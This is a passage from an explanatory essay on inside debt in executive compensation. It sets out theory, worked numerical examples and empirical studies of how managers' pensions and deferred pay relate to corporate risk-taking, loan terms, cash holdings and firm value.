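A safe company with $10 million to spend on its manager's incentives could grant 10% of the shares and 10% of the debt. Extra effort would then earn the manager $1 million. For the same money, the company could grant 16.7% of the shares and slightly under 5.6% of the debt, which would raise the reward for effort to $1.67 million. β/α would be close to 1/3, so shifting slightly from equity to debt would still deter the bad gamble. If the effort costs the manager the equivalent of $1.5 million, the manager would make it under the second package but not the first. Spending everything on shares would raise the reward to $2.5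 million, but the manager would then take the bad gamble.

Edmans and Liu find two situations in which relatively more debt can improve effort as well as project choice. One is when bankruptcy is likely, as in the last row of the table, where most of the improvement goes to creditors. The other is when effort raises the company's liquidation value. For instance, a manager might keep a failing factory in good enough order to sell. If that work adds no value when the company survives, the manager gains from it only by holding debt, not shares.

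Under the model, the best mix of pay therefore differs between companies. Young, growing firms that depend on risky strategies should pay managers mainly in equity. Debt is more useful where failure is a real danger and the manager's decisions strongly affect what creditors would recover. Edmans and Liu give the example of leveraged buyouts, in which an investor takes over a mature company, often with heavy borrowing, and holds both its debt and its equity. In a City AM column, Edmans repeats that debt-based pay will not suit every firm.

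Edmans also sees an advantage in combining debt and equity because the mix is "self-balancing". When the company prospers, the manager's shares become worth much more than the debt. When it struggles, the shares lose value and the debt makes up most of what the manager still has to lose. This works only if the board doesn't adjust the holdings. Suppose the manager has 10% of each claim and the company's equity falls in value from 40 to 10. If the board grants enough new shares to bring the manager's stake back to its old value of 4, the manager will own 40% of the equity but still only 10% of the debt. Relative leverage then falls from 1 to 1/4 even though the company is closer to failure.

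Later theory supports the claim about effort more than the claim about risk. Zhao, in *Inside debt and managerial risk taking*, also finds that debt can make a highly skilled manager work hard to revive a company in default, whereas a fixed wage may not. But in Zhao's model, debt reduces risk-taking only when it is relatively cheap to change how volatile the company is. In the example, the manager can choose between the safe project and a gamble at no cost, so the example falls within this special case. A manager who would have to sell a division or retrain the staff to make the company safer might not do so, even when holding debt.

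Pollock, Switzer and Wang (2021), in *CEO Equity vs. Inside Debt and the Dynamics of Firm Performance*, defend the original rule with data on US companies from 2006 to 2016. They find that the closer the debt-to-equity ratio in a chief executive's pay is to the company's own, the higher the company's Tobin's Q, which is its market value divided by the book value of its assets.

This evidence only weakly supports equal fractions. The measure of inside debt counts the year's increase in the pension and the year's contribution to deferred pay, not everything the company owes the executive. The gap can also be small for reasons unrelated to good incentives. A young company with hardly any debt and no executive pension nearly satisfies the rule by accident, and investors often value such companies highly.

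### Paying for the company's total value

If holding equal fractions of debt and equity makes the manager's payoff proportional to V, a company could pay the manager a percentage of its total value instead of giving them debt. Hart and Moore (1994) argue in *Debt and Seniority* that if managers had no selfish aims, a company could reward them according to its total net market value rather than its equity value alone, and the conflict between shareholders and creditors would disappear.

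The company would have to know the market value of its debt as well as of its shares. Listed shares have a price every day, but bank loans, leases and pension promises often don't. If the company counted these debts at the amount it owes, the manager would again be paid like a shareholder. With the debt always entered at 60, the safe project would score 40 + 60 = 100 and the bad gamble would score 45 + 60 = 105.

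The manager's percentage should also be of net value. If a company borrows 20 and spends it on a project worth 10, its gross value rises by 10 even though its owners and existing creditors are 10 worse off. A manager paid a percentage of gross value could therefore earn more by raising money and making the company bigger. To prevent this, the contract must subtract new money from investors and add back what the company has paid out to them.

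Hart and Moore's main objection is that managers also want things investors don't, such as power and perks. A manager who receives 1% of net value would lose only $100,000 in pay from the project above, and running a larger company may easily be worth more than that to the manager. Hart and Moore assume, as an extreme case, that no affordable payment could stop a manager from expanding. A manager who holds equal fractions of the debt and equity gets the same payoff, so the same problem arises. Inside debt can therefore resolve the conflict between shareholders and creditors while both groups remain in conflict with the manager.

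In their model, the company's debt to outsiders restrains such a manager. Existing senior debt is repaid first, so the manager can finance a new project only if what remains of the company's assets and the project's return is enough to repay whoever funds it. If a company has assets that will be worth 100 and no cash to spare, a project that costs 20 and returns 10 can go ahead only if the company owes 90 or less, since 100 + 10 − 90 = 20. A project that costs 20 and returns 25 can go ahead if the company owes up to 105. A debt between 90 and 105 therefore blocks the bad project and allows the good one. In practice nobody knows these numbers when the company borrows, so some debts will block good projects and others will allow bad ones.

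### Paying for a low CDS spread

Bolton and colleagues propose using the CDS spread instead, the yearly price of insurance against the company's default. Their model concerns a bank whose lenders cannot see how much risk it takes. Once they have fixed their interest rate, further risk does not raise the bank's borrowing costs. CDS traders, by assumption, do see the risk after the bank has borrowed. The manager's pay is

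Pay = w + s_E × P_E + s_D × (P̄ − P_CDS)

where w is a fixed wage, P_E the value of the equity, P_CDS the bank's spread and P̄ a benchmark spread. The weights s_E and s_D determine how strongly pay depends on each price. In the simplest version of the model, the best value of s_D/s_E is the repayment that the bank promises on its debt when it takes the right amount of risk.

For the example company, that repayment is $60 million, so a manager with 10% of the equity should lose $6 million multiplied by the spread. Under the safe project, the spread is zero and the manager keeps shares worth $4 million. Under the bad gamble, creditors lose half their money half the time, so a fair spread is 25%. The manager's shares are worth $4.5 million, and the deduction of $1.5 million leaves $3 million. Under the good gamble, the spread is 16.7%, the shares are worth $6 million, and the deduction of $1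 million leaves $5 million. Compared with the safe project, the manager therefore loses $1 million from the bad gamble and gains $1 million from the good one. A manager with 10% of both the debt and the equity would face the same gains and losses, because the deduction equals 10% of creditors' expected loss.

If prices were perfect, holding equal fractions of debt and equity, receiving a share of total value, and being paid by the CDS formula would all lead a manager to the same decisions. Bolton and colleagues prefer CDS spreads for practical reasons. A spread responds now to a default that may come years later, so the company need not defer the manager's pay. Managers usually value deferred pay less. CDS contracts are also more uniform than bonds, which differ in their maturity, seniority and covenants. A manager who receives bonds may also owe income tax on them before being allowed to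 sell any.

The formula needs an active CDS market, which most companies don't have. Bolton and colleagues found only 27 listed banks with daily CDS prices around the pay disclosures of 2007. Prices can also react late. Among 18 large US financial institutions, the market value of equity relative to assets began to fall at the end of 2006, but CDS spreads did not start rising until the second quarter of 2007. They then rose from about 0.2% to 2.8% within a year.

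Bolton and colleagues argue that their scheme would still have prevented the large bonuses that banks awarded in 2008 and 2009, but that depends on the benchmark. They suggest comparing each bank's spread with the average for all banks, which avoids punishing a manager for a general panic. If every bank takes the same risk and all spreads rise together, though, the formula cuts no bonuses. A fixed benchmark would have cut bonuses throughout the industry, including those of careful managers.

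A manager might also keep the spread low without making the company safer. In a thin market, a few trades by a friendly investor could move the price. Risk that traders cannot see is a more serious problem. The published version of Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015) gives unobservable tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, as one reason shareholders may not want pay of this kind. A bank that insures others against rare disasters collects fees every year, and its profits may look safe until a disaster happens. Creditors who expect a government rescue also keep the spread low, even if taxpayers would bear a heavy loss.

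Any of these contracts can fail if shareholders can change it after the company borrows. Suppose lenders have paid the full $60 million because the manager holds 10% of the debt and 10% of the shares. The bad gamble would cost the manager $1 million and gain the other shareholders $4.5 million. Those shareholders could secretly pay the manager $2 million to take it, and both sides would profit at the expense of the outside creditors. Bolton and colleagues think that mandatory disclosure of executive pay makes such deals much harder.

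Disclosure doesn't help when lenders have no reason to read it. Depositors with government insurance don't demand more interest from a riskier bank. Even if the insurer charges a fair fee for the risk it expects, the bank's shareholders can gain by then taking more risk. Bolton and colleagues conclude that bank shareholders would not choose the right pay contract even if they could commit to it, and that a regulator would have to require it.

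## What companies with large inside debt do differently

Researchers cannot see the projects a manager turned down, so they check whether companies that owe their chief executives a lot are less volatile, borrow less or hold more cash than others. Most of this work covers large American companies outside banking. It is largely correlational, and some of the correlations come partly from the way researchers measure the incentive.

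### Measuring the incentive

The usual measure is relative leverage, the manager's debt-to-equity ratio divided by the company's. Li, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Adjusted Inside Debt*, call it k. The company's debt here normally means what it has borrowed, not what it owes its executives. This causes trouble when a company has borrowed very little. Take a company worth $100 million whose chief executive has a SERP worth $3 million and shares worth $4 million, a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.75. Leaving the SERP out of the company's debt, k depends on its borrowing as follows:

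| Company has borrowed | Company's debt-to-equity ratio | Relative leverage k |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $30 million | 0.43 | 1.75 |
| $10 million | 0.11 | 6.75 |
| $1 million | 0.01 | 74 |
| Nothing | 0 | Undefined |

The executive holds the same pension and the same shares in every row. A few companies with tiny debts can therefore dominate an average, and a company with no debt has no value of k. Researchers can leave such companies out, use the logarithm of k, or record only whether k is above 1. Sundaram and Yermack drop 81 yearly observations, about 5% of their sample, in which the company had almost no debt to default on. Li and colleagues keep companies with a k of 10 or more, and report that removing them doesn't affect their results.

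Share options cause a different problem because their value has to be estimated with a formula, and most studies use Black-Scholes. Ignoring interest and dividends, a six-year option to buy a $100 share for $100 is worth about $19 if the share's yearly volatility is 20%, and about $38 if it is 40%. An executive at the more volatile company therefore appears to hold more equity, and has a lower k, than an executive with the same pension and options at the less volatile one. This would produce some link between low k and high volatility even if managers had no influence on risk.

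An option's value also understates how strongly it ties the executive to the share price, because options typically rise and fall by a larger percentage than shares do. If the company in the first row of the table replaced half of the executive's shares with options worth $2 million, k would stay at 0.5. If the options move twice as much as the shares, a 10% rise in the share price earns the executive $200,000 on the remaining shares and $400,000 on the options. Together, these gains are 15% of the $4 million that all shareholders gain, although the executive holds only 10% of the equity by value.

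The relative incentive ratio corrects for this by comparing changes in value instead of the values themselves. For a small change in the company's value, it divides the change in the manager's debt by the change in the manager's equity, then divides the result by the same ratio for the company's outside investors. The executive with options holds 5% of the debt and gets 15% of any change in the equity, so the ratio is about 0.33 instead of 0.5. The two measures are equal for a manager who holds only ordinary debt and shares. The correction still depends on an option formula, and it doesn't help with companies that have no debt.

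### Distance to default

In their working paper, Sundaram and Yermack use the same 237 companies to test whether a company is safer when its chief executive has more inside debt. They compare each company across years and, in a second version, each chief executive across years. This removes the effect of any differences between companies that stay the same over the period, such as being a utility. They also adjust for company size, debt, and conditions that affect all companies in a given year.

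When the chief executive's debt-to-equity ratio was higher than the company's, distance to default was 0.31 higher in the first comparison and 0.44 higher in the second. The sample average was 3.15. A company with assets of 100 and a default point of 60 is at that average if the yearly standard deviation of its assets is 12.7. To gain between 0.31 and 0.44, it would have to reduce the standard deviation by about 9% to 12%, or lower the default point to between 54 and 56. A manager could plausibly make a change of that size.

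But some of this difference probably comes from the measure. In the table above, reducing the company's borrowing from $60 million to $30 million raises k past 1 with no change in the executive's pay, and also moves the company further from default. Sundaram and Yermack adjust for debt as a share of the company's book value, but their comparison of the two ratios uses the market value of its shares, so the adjustment is unlikely to remove the whole problem.

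They also run the test with the manager's pension divided by his or her equity, which leaves out the company's borrowing. Distance to default then rises by about 0.14 for every increase of 1 in the ratio, which is a very large increase. The average ratio was 0.05 for chief executives aged 46 to 50 and 0.27 for those aged 61 to 65. That difference goes with a gain of only 0.03 in distance to default. For the company with assets of 100, this is the same as reducing the standard deviation from 12.7 to 12.6. This version of the test has its own biases. A fall in the share price raises the manager's ratio and brings the company closer to default, which would hide a real effect. Greater volatility lowers the ratio by making options more valuable, which would exaggerate the effect.

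Plots of the same data suggest that companies whose chief executives have larger pensions get credit rating upgrades more often and spend less on investment and research. Both patterns come mainly from the few executives with the largest pensions, and neither was statistically significant in a regression.

*Executive pensions, compensation leverage, and firm risk* (White, 2018) extends the analysis to other senior executives, using 8,965 yearly observations of individuals at 272 companies. The sample is much larger than Sundaram and Yermack's mainly because it includes several people per company, so it adds less independent evidence than its size suggests. White finds that the effects of inside debt on risk are clearest where the chief executive and the other executives have a similar balance of debt and equity, and disappear where the balance differs greatly. This makes sense if executives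 make major decisions together.

White also finds that most of the effect disappears when the company funds the pensions through a rabbi trust. This is surprising, because such a trust doesn't protect the pensions from the company's creditors. Executives may feel safer than they legally are, or the companies that set up these trusts may differ in other ways.

### Volatility, research and diversification

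Cassell, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Seeking safety*, examine how managers with large inside debt might make a company safer. They study companies in the S&P 1500, which includes small and medium-sized companies as well as large ones, and use four versions of the relative debt-to-equity measure. They find that companies where this measure is higher later have less volatile share returns, which they attribute partly to more conservative investment and financing. These companies spend less on research and development, spread their business across more activities, keep more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) and have less debt.

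Each of these choices would help a creditor. Research often fails, and a failed project leaves little to sell. Diversification makes a company's total value steadier. If a company divides its assets equally between two unrelated businesses, each with a yearly standard deviation of 20%, their combined value has a standard deviation of about 14%. Shareholders gain little from this, since they can buy shares in both kinds of business themselves, but a manager cannot spread a pension over several employers. Working capital helps the company pay its bills in a bad year.

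The result for debt is the hardest to interpret, because k, the measure of inside debt, depends partly on the company's own debt. A company that borrows little will have a high k whatever its manager prefers. The result for research has a different weakness. Wei and Yermack note that inside debt is more common at larger companies in slow-growing sectors such as manufacturing, utilities and transport. A water company spends less on research than a drug company for reasons unrelated to its chief executive's pension. Comparing companies of similar size in the same industry reduces this problem, but an old, steady company may still differ from a young competitor in both its pension plan and its research spending.

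Li and colleagues repeated the volatility test and obtained very similar results. They also argue that k ignores an important factor, the risk that the executive won't be paid, because it counts inside debt at the amount the company has promised. An executive who is certain to receive a pension has no reason to protect it, however large it is. Li and colleagues therefore adjust inside debt for the probability of default and how much creditors would recover.

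This adjusted measure predicts volatility only slightly better than k across all companies. The improvement is larger among companies with high credit risk, such as those rated below investment grade or recently downgraded. For both measures, the link between inside debt and caution was also stronger during the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008. This fits the theory, since creditors have more to fear when default is more likely.

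The adjustment itself is less convincing. Li and colleagues subtract the expected loss from the promised value, so an executive's pension counts for less at a riskier company, yet they argue that this executive has more reason to be careful. In their 2009 example, Cardinal Health had a higher k than Corning but a lower adjusted figure, although they describe Cardinal's debt as investment grade and Corning's as junk. Subtracting expected losses should have increased Cardinal's lead. The finding that caution is stronger at risky companies is more useful than the new measure, because it also holds for the simple measure during the crisis.

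### What lenders charge

If inside debt makes managers more careful, lenders who know about it should offer better terms. Anantharaman, Fang and Gong test this in *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* on loans taken out by companies between 2006 and 2008. Companies that owed more to their chief executives paid lower interest and accepted fewer covenants.

The whole effect on loan terms came from SERPs. Ordinary pensions and deferred compensation plans, which are less like a creditor's claim, had no similar effect. Interest rates were also lower if the executive could collect the money only after the loan was due. If an executive will retire in three years and take the whole pension as a lump sum, a lender with a seven-year loan can count on the incentive for only the first three years.

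This pattern is better evidence than the average effect alone, because many features of a company could explain why it pays both large executive pensions and low interest. An old, profitable company might do both, but it would probably also have a generous ordinary pension plan, and ordinary plans show no such link with the interest rate. The difference between SERPs and the other plans suggests that lenders consider what the manager would lose in a bankruptcy. But interest rates reflect only what lenders expect, and lenders might be wrong about how managers will behave.

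Sundaram and Yermack's estimates give a rough idea of how much cheaper a loan ought to be. If changes in a company's value followed a normal distribution, a company 3.15 standard deviations from default would have a 0.08% chance of defaulting within a year. An extra 0.31 to 0.44 standard deviations would reduce this to between 0.02% and 0.03%. If lenders lose half their money in a default, they could charge about 0.03 percentage points (3 basis points) less, which would save the company about $30,000 a year on a $100 million loan.

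The same gain is worth far more to a company in difficulty. At 1.5 standard deviations from default, the yearly chance of default is about 6.7%, and the gain would reduce it to between 2.6% and 3.5%. The fair interest rate would fall by between 1.6 and 2 percentage points, saving up to $2 million a year on the same loan. These figures are illustrations, because real companies default more often than the bell curve implies, and the estimates are averages that may not apply to companies close to default.

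Lenders' terms may also depend on the kind of debt a company uses. *CEO Inside Debt and Firm Debt* finds that S&P 1500 companies with high inside debt between 2006 and 2011 tended to concentrate their borrowing in commercial loans and drawn credit lines. Banks often monitor such borrowers more closely than bondholders can, so this monitoring, as well as managers' pensions, may keep the companies cautious.

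### Cash and dividends

A company can also protect its creditors by holding cash. Liu, Mauer and Zhang (2014), in *Firm cash holdings and CEO inside debt*, find that companies hold more cash when their chief executives have more inside debt. The relation is stronger at companies with more debt, where creditors face more risk, and weaker at companies that struggle to raise money. Those companies probably have less freedom to build up a reserve, and a good reason to keep one regardless of the manager's pay.

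Paying dividends or buying back shares has the opposite effect, since the cash leaves the company and creditors can no longer claim it. Sundaram and Yermack work out what a payout does to a manager who holds a fraction α of the shares and β of the debt. For each dollar paid out, the manager gains

(α − β) × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is the part of a one-dollar change in the company's value that reaches its shareholders. A manager with equal fractions is indifferent. If the manager has 10% of the shares and 25% of the debt, and Δ is 0.8, a dividend of $1 million brings in $100,000 but reduces the value of the manager's claims by $130,000. At a company that is certain to repay its debts, Δ is 1 and the manager loses nothing from a payout however much inside debt there is.

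The paper's evidence on actual payouts is weak. Within the same company over time, an extra $10 million of pension is associated with a dividend yield about 0.12 percentage points lower, or $12 million a year for a $10 billion company. Allowing for the manager's shares and options reduces the difference to about 0.07 points, which is not statistically significant. Comparing the same chief executive over time gives results close to zero, and share buybacks show little relation to pensions. Share options have a clearer effect on dividends, because a dividend lowers the share price and most option holders are not compensated for the drop.

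### Less risk is not the same as more value

Nearly all these results concern risk, so they don't show that companies with more inside debt are better run. In the earlier example of a company that owed 60, turning down the bad gamble raised the company's average value by 10, and turning down the good one lowered it by 10. Either refusal would appear in these studies as lower volatility and a greater distance to default. Researchers need some measure of value to tell whether the caution helped the company.

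The evidence on cash suggests that some of the caution is costly to shareholders. Liu and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of cash adds less to the value of a company's shares when the chief executive has more inside debt. *CEO inside debt and the value of excess cash* reports a similar result for cash beyond what a company would normally need, based on 876 US companies between 2006 and 2013.

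Creditors get part of the benefit of any cash reserve. If a company that owes $60 will be worth either $150 or $30 with equal chance, adding $10 in cash gives shareholders $10 more if it succeeds and creditors $10 more if it fails. Each added dollar is therefore worth 50 cents to shareholders on average. But this doesn't easily explain why cash is worth less to shareholders as inside debt rises, because inside debt should make a company safer, and shareholders should get more of the cash when failure is less likely. A more likely reason is that shareholders expect a cautious manager to leave the money idle.

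Brisker and Wang, in *CEO's Inside Debt and Dynamics of Capital Structure*, find a similar drawback in borrowing decisions. Most companies have a level of debt that would suit their shareholders best, since interest reduces their tax bill but too much debt risks bankruptcy. They argue that an excessively cautious chief executive borrows less than this. Such a manager reduces debt quickly when the company has too much, but is slow to borrow when it has too little. A manager who only wanted the right amount of debt would correct both mistakes at the same speed. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), they point out that many chief executives are already more cautious than shareholders would like, and inside debt may make them even more so.

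Whether extra caution helps may depend on the manager. In *CEO Overconfidence*, Long and Krieger (2026) study chief executives who overestimate their chances of success. They compare inside debt at a large sample of US companies with an estimate of the best amount for each company. Overconfident chief executives tend to take more risk, particularly in research and development. This tendency is weaker where the company owes them more than the estimated best amount, and stronger where it owes them less. Long and Krieger also find that overconfidence raises a company's value, especially when inside debt is above the estimated best amount.

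The earlier example shows how this could happen if a manager believes that every gamble has a two-thirds chance of success, when the real chance is one half. With equal fractions of the debt and equity, this manager takes the bad gamble, because it seems to be worth 110 on average, compared with 100 for the safe project. The manager refuses it only if relative leverage is above 2, and still accepts the good gamble until relative leverage reaches 6. At a relative leverage of 4, the overconfident manager therefore correctly refuses the bad gamble and accepts the good one, while a realistic manager would refuse both.

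A board that understood this would give overconfident managers more inside debt, but studies disagree on whether boards do. Long and Krieger find that overconfident chief executives are further below the best amount than others. *Agency Cost of Debt and Inside Debt*, by Galariotis, Louca and colleagues, finds that overconfident executives have stronger inside debt incentives, using data on US companies from 2006 to 2019. Both could be right if overconfident managers have more inside debt than others but fall further short of the amount they need. The definition of overconfidence may also matter. A common test classifies executives as overconfident if they keep options they could already exercise at a large profit. Those options count as inside equity, so these executives will tend to have lower relative leverage for that reason alone.

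The most favourable recent evidence on whether inside debt benefits shareholders comes from insiders' share purchases. *How Corporate Insiders Perceive CEO Inside Debt* (Brisker, Outlaw and Smith, 2024) finds that insiders, such as directors and officers, buy more of their company's shares when the chief executive has more inside debt relative to equity pay. The relation appears only in trades that seem to use information about the company, not in routine ones, and it is stronger among directors and officers and at companies in financial distress. Brisker and colleagues conclude that insiders expect inside debt to benefit shareholders.

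A falling share price could be a simpler explanation for at least some of this. It reduces the value of the chief executive's equity, which raises the ratio of inside debt to equity. Insiders who think the price has fallen too far will buy shares at the same time, regardless of the pension. This would happen most often at distressed companies, where the relation is strongest. Brisker and colleagues control for other influences on trading and get similar results from further statistical tests, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

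Insiders' purchases are also an indirect measure of value, because an insider can profit even at a badly run company if its shares sell for less than they are worth. When companies first disclosed large inside debt in 2007, their share prices fell and their bond prices rose, which suggests that outside investors were less enthusiastic about the shares than insiders were.

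## Whether inside debt causes the caution

Sundaram and Yermack found that companies were further from default when their chief executives had large pensions relative to their equity, but the pensions may not be the cause. Pensions grow with age and service, so the largest ones mostly belong to managers in their sixties who have spent decades at an old and stable company. These managers may avoid gambles to protect their reputations, or because a risky project would pay off only after they retire. Some companies, such as electric utilities, are also fairly safe whoever runs them.

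A company's safety may also lead its executives to hold more inside debt. Executives who can choose how much pay to defer will defer more if the company looks certain to repay them. Wei and Yermack cite a study by Joseph Gerakos in which pensions were larger at companies with strong credit and low risk. This could be because pensions make companies safer or because safe companies offer larger pensions. Following the same executive over time only partly separates these explanations, because a pension grows fastest in the last years before retirement, when the executive may be growing more cautious anyway.

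Companies don't assign pensions at random, so comparing executives who have them with those who don't doesn't reliably show whether inside debt causes caution. The better studies use events that changed inside debt, or what investors knew about it, for reasons unrelated to the company's risk.

### The disclosures of 2007

Wei and Yermack use the new disclosure rules of early 2007 for an event study, which measures how prices move when new information arrives. They study the 231 non-financial companies whose first reports revealed what they owed their chief executives. They measure the returns on the companies' shares and on 911 of their bonds on the day each company filed its report and the day after, then subtract the returns that general market movements would predict.

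Looking at bond price changes on the filing date avoids much of the problem of age and company type. Investors already knew that a company was an old utility with a 62-year-old chief executive, so those facts alone cannot explain why its bond prices moved that day.

At the 105 companies where relative leverage was above 1, bond prices rose by an average of 0.027%, or $27 on bonds worth $100,000. Where it was 1 or less, they fell by 0.024%. Share prices did not fall on average in either group. The fall that Wei and Yermack report comes from a regression, which shows that once relative leverage was above 1, shares did worse the higher it was. A later version of the study, by Wei and Yermack (2010), in *Deferred Compensation, Risk, and Company Value*, covers 244 companies and gives larger estimates:

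| Change for each increase of 1 in relative leverage above 1 | 231 companies | 244 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share price, over two days | −0.11% | −0.30% |
| Bond price, over two days | +0.014% | +0.017% |
| Total company value, over two days | −0.07% | −0.24% |
| Volatility of the shares, 90 days after filing against 90 days before | −2.5% | −3.6% |
| Volatility of the bonds, same periods | −5.3% | −8.2% |

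All of these estimates are statistically significant, but they depend on how the researchers value the executives' equity. The later version also counts unvested and performance shares, which raises the median executive's equity from $19.5 million to $35.0 million and lowers the proportion of executives with relative leverage above 1 from 45% to 29%. The published article, *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (Wei and Yermack, 2011), reports changes in the same directions.

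The later version adds evidence from options and credit default swaps (CDS). Option prices at 178 companies implied that, within three days, investors lowered their expectations of volatility by 2% to 3% for each increase of 1 in relative leverage above 1. The CDS evidence is weaker. Wei and Yermack report that spreads fell as relative leverage rose, but the average spread at companies with relative leverage above 1 rose slightly.

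The effects are small in dollar terms. The median company in the 231-company version had shares worth $7.8 billion. For a company of that size with about $1.5 billion of debt, the estimates imply that shareholders lost about $8.8 million and creditors gained about $0.2 million if the chief executive's relative leverage turned out to be 2 instead of 1.

The fall in total value matters more for the theory than the transfer does. In the example of the company that owes 60, bonds would rise and shares would fall whether the manager refused the bad gamble or the good one, so those movements show only that investors expect caution. Total value would fall only if the manager refused the good gamble. A company could also recover a pure transfer by borrowing more cheaply later, but it could not recover lost value this way, because nobody receives that value.

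The fall therefore fits Jensen and Meckling's warning that a manager with relatively more debt than equity will be too cautious. The theory also predicts that total value rises as relative leverage approaches 1 from below. Both versions of the study estimate a small rise there, but neither estimate is statistically significant. The disclosures are therefore stronger evidence that too much inside debt is harmful than that the right amount is beneficial.

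A simpler explanation for the fall in share prices is that investors discovered how generous the board had been. The pensions themselves probably cost too little to account for the whole fall. At the company above, an increase of 1 in relative leverage corresponds to only about $4 million of extra inside debt, less than half of what shareholders lost. But a surprisingly large pension may be a sign that the board is lax about other spending too. Wei and Yermack read every filing and adjust for nine other kinds of news, such as the nomination of new directors or the first disclosure of private flights, but the same documents contained much other information about pay. A lax board would not explain why bond prices rose. That rise was very small, though, and was measured from dealers' quotes because most of the bonds seldom trade.

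Bond yields over a longer period offer some further support. Before the filings, relative leverage above 1 was unrelated to the gap between a company's bond yields and government bond yields. Afterwards, each increase of 1 went with a gap about 0.03 percentage points smaller, and the relation grew stronger each month until August 2007. But credit markets were deteriorating by that summer, and investors may have been moving towards safe, mature companies in ways the study's adjustments for credit rating and volatility don't fully capture.

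Wei and Yermack also divide the companies by the chief executive's age. Among the 170 with a chief executive under 60, the results for shares, bonds and total value all hold, so the pattern is not just a contrast between old managers and young ones. Among the other 74, the estimated fall in share prices is at least as large, but the estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant.

An event study of this kind measures what investors believe, and they may simply have believed the theory. The filings did not change anyone's pension, so a manager with a reason to be careful had already had that reason for years. Investors who learned of it might expect less risk in future, as the option prices imply, but that does not easily explain why the shares themselves became steadier within 90 days.

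### Instruments and pension freezes

Other researchers try to isolate the part of inside debt that has nothing to do with the company's risk. They use an instrument, a factor that changes inside debt and should affect risk only through that change. They first predict each executive's inside debt from the instrument, then test whether companies with higher predicted amounts take less risk.

The chief executive's age is a common choice of instrument, because pensions tend to grow with age. It works only if, pensions aside, older managers are no more cautious than younger ones, which is in doubt. Li and Zhao (2020), in *Inside debt and firm risk-taking*, use it to study large British companies. Companies whose chief executives have large pensions relative to their equity appear to have steadier share prices and to spend less on research, as the theory predicts. But when Li and Zhao compare the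 same companies before and after changes in tax law, these effects disappear. The age instrument may therefore be measuring the effects of age itself.

State income tax is a more promising instrument. An executive who defers a $1 million bonus in a state with a 10% income tax, then retires to a state with no income tax, may avoid $100,000 of state tax. Executives in high-tax states should therefore defer more pay than similar executives elsewhere. The instrument is valid only if a state's tax rate affects a company's risk solely through deferred pay.

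It is easier to believe that state income taxes are related to a company's risk only through inside debt than to believe the same of an executive's age, but it is still doubtful. High-tax states have different industries from low-tax ones, and income tax also affects how much executives value options and bonuses. Studying changes in a state's tax rate would remove the effect of lasting differences between states, but states often raise taxes during recessions, when companies' risks are changing too.

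Pension freezes provide a different test. When a company freezes its plan, employees keep the pension benefits they have earned but earn no more. Choy, Lin and Officer (2014), as summarised by Li and Zhao, find that freezes at American companies lead to more total risk, as one would expect if pensions had made managers more cautious. The test assumes that changes in risk that were coming anyway did not prompt the freezes.

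A company in trouble has good reason to freeze its pension plan to cut costs, and its shares will probably become more volatile whether or not it does. Li and Zhao also cite a study by Joshua Rauh in which companies invested less when they had to put more into their pension funds. The money saved by a freeze may therefore allow a company to invest more and take more risk without any change in the manager's incentives.

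A freeze also removes less inside debt than it may seem to. The 55-year-old manager in the earlier example has earned a pension of $0.8 million a year, now worth $4.2 million. The manager keeps all of this after a freeze, and it will be worth about $8.3 million by age 65, compared with $12.4 million if the plan continues. Ordinary pensions are also largely safe in a bankruptcy, so freezing one should hardly affect a manager's caution unless the company freezes the SERP as well. The theory could not easily explain a large rise in risk soon after a freeze.

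### Why companies owe their managers money

It is hard to tell whether inside debt causes the caution, partly because nobody knows why some companies have so much more inside debt than others. If boards chose the amount to reassure lenders, they would choose more where they expected managers to take too much risk, and simple comparisons could understate inside debt's effect on caution. The main rival explanations for the amount are tax advantages and managers' bargaining power.

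Evidence from Britain strongly supports the tax explanation. In 2006 the government limited the pension savings that could receive tax relief to £215,000 a year and £1.5 million over a lifetime. In 2011 it cut the yearly limit from £255,000 to £50,000, although two years earlier it had said the limit would not change until 2016. Li and Zhao follow 126 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, from 2003 to 2016. They exclude banks and utilities. Of the chief executives with a formula-based pension, 81% exceeded at least one limit.

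Companies responded by paying cash instead of pensions. Li and Zhao estimate that, compared with 2003, formula-based pensions fell more than twice as far after the 2011 cut as after the 2006 reform. Executives who had been over the limits before 2006 gave up the most. Some companies followed the limits closely even with ordinary pension savings accounts. The retailer Kingfisher, for example, contributed £208,000 to its chief executive's pension in 2010 and £49,400 in 2011.

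Li and Zhao conclude that companies use these pensions to reduce tax, not to moderate risk. That goes a little too far, because keeping the pensions would have been very expensive. If an executive pays tax at 40%, £100,000 in cash leaves £60,000. If the company instead puts the £100,000 into a pension above the yearly limit, the executive owes £40,000 immediately and, ignoring investment returns, another £40,000 when the pension is paid, which leaves £20,000. A company that switches to cash shows that it thinks the creditor's incentive is worth less than £40,000 for every £100,000 of pension, but it may still think the incentive is worth something.

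Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson stress managers' power, arguing that pensions let executives take pay that shareholders don't notice. In 2000, Jack Welch's pension grew by more than his salary and bonus combined, but the old disclosure rules required General Electric to give a dollar figure only for the salary and bonus. Jackson and Honigsberg (2016) study the contracts behind executives' retirement pay and find that, even under the new rules, companies don't disclose the full amount or the form of the payouts. They also find that many payouts do little to discourage risk.

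Alces and Galle (2012), in *The False Promise of Risk-Reducing Incentive Pay*, test whether companies use inside debt to reassure lenders. If they did, companies that borrowed more should owe their chief executives more in pensions and deferred pay. They find relatively little sign of this in their own data. Managers' power, past commitments and the make-up of the board explain the amounts owed better than borrowing does.

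Sundaram and Yermack, however, found larger pensions at companies with more debt, as did Li and Zhao in Britain. The test is also rough, because in Edmans and Liu's theory a company with heavy but safe debts may need little inside debt.

The evidence on boards does not clearly favour the power explanation either. If managers extracted these pensions from weak boards, companies with more independent directors should grant less. Alces and Galle find that these companies grant more, and suggest that the directors are themselves averse to risk. In Britain, Li and Zhao find that they grant less. University of Surrey research, reported in AlphaGalileo's *Firms with independent board members are more willing to challenge risky CEO pay structures*, found that more independent boards moved faster to correct a chief executive's inside debt. Overconfident chief executives have more inside debt than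 others, but Galariotis and colleagues find that the difference is larger where the chief executive has less influence over pay, which looks more like a board's decision than a manager's.

### Whether pay adopted for tax reasons can change behaviour

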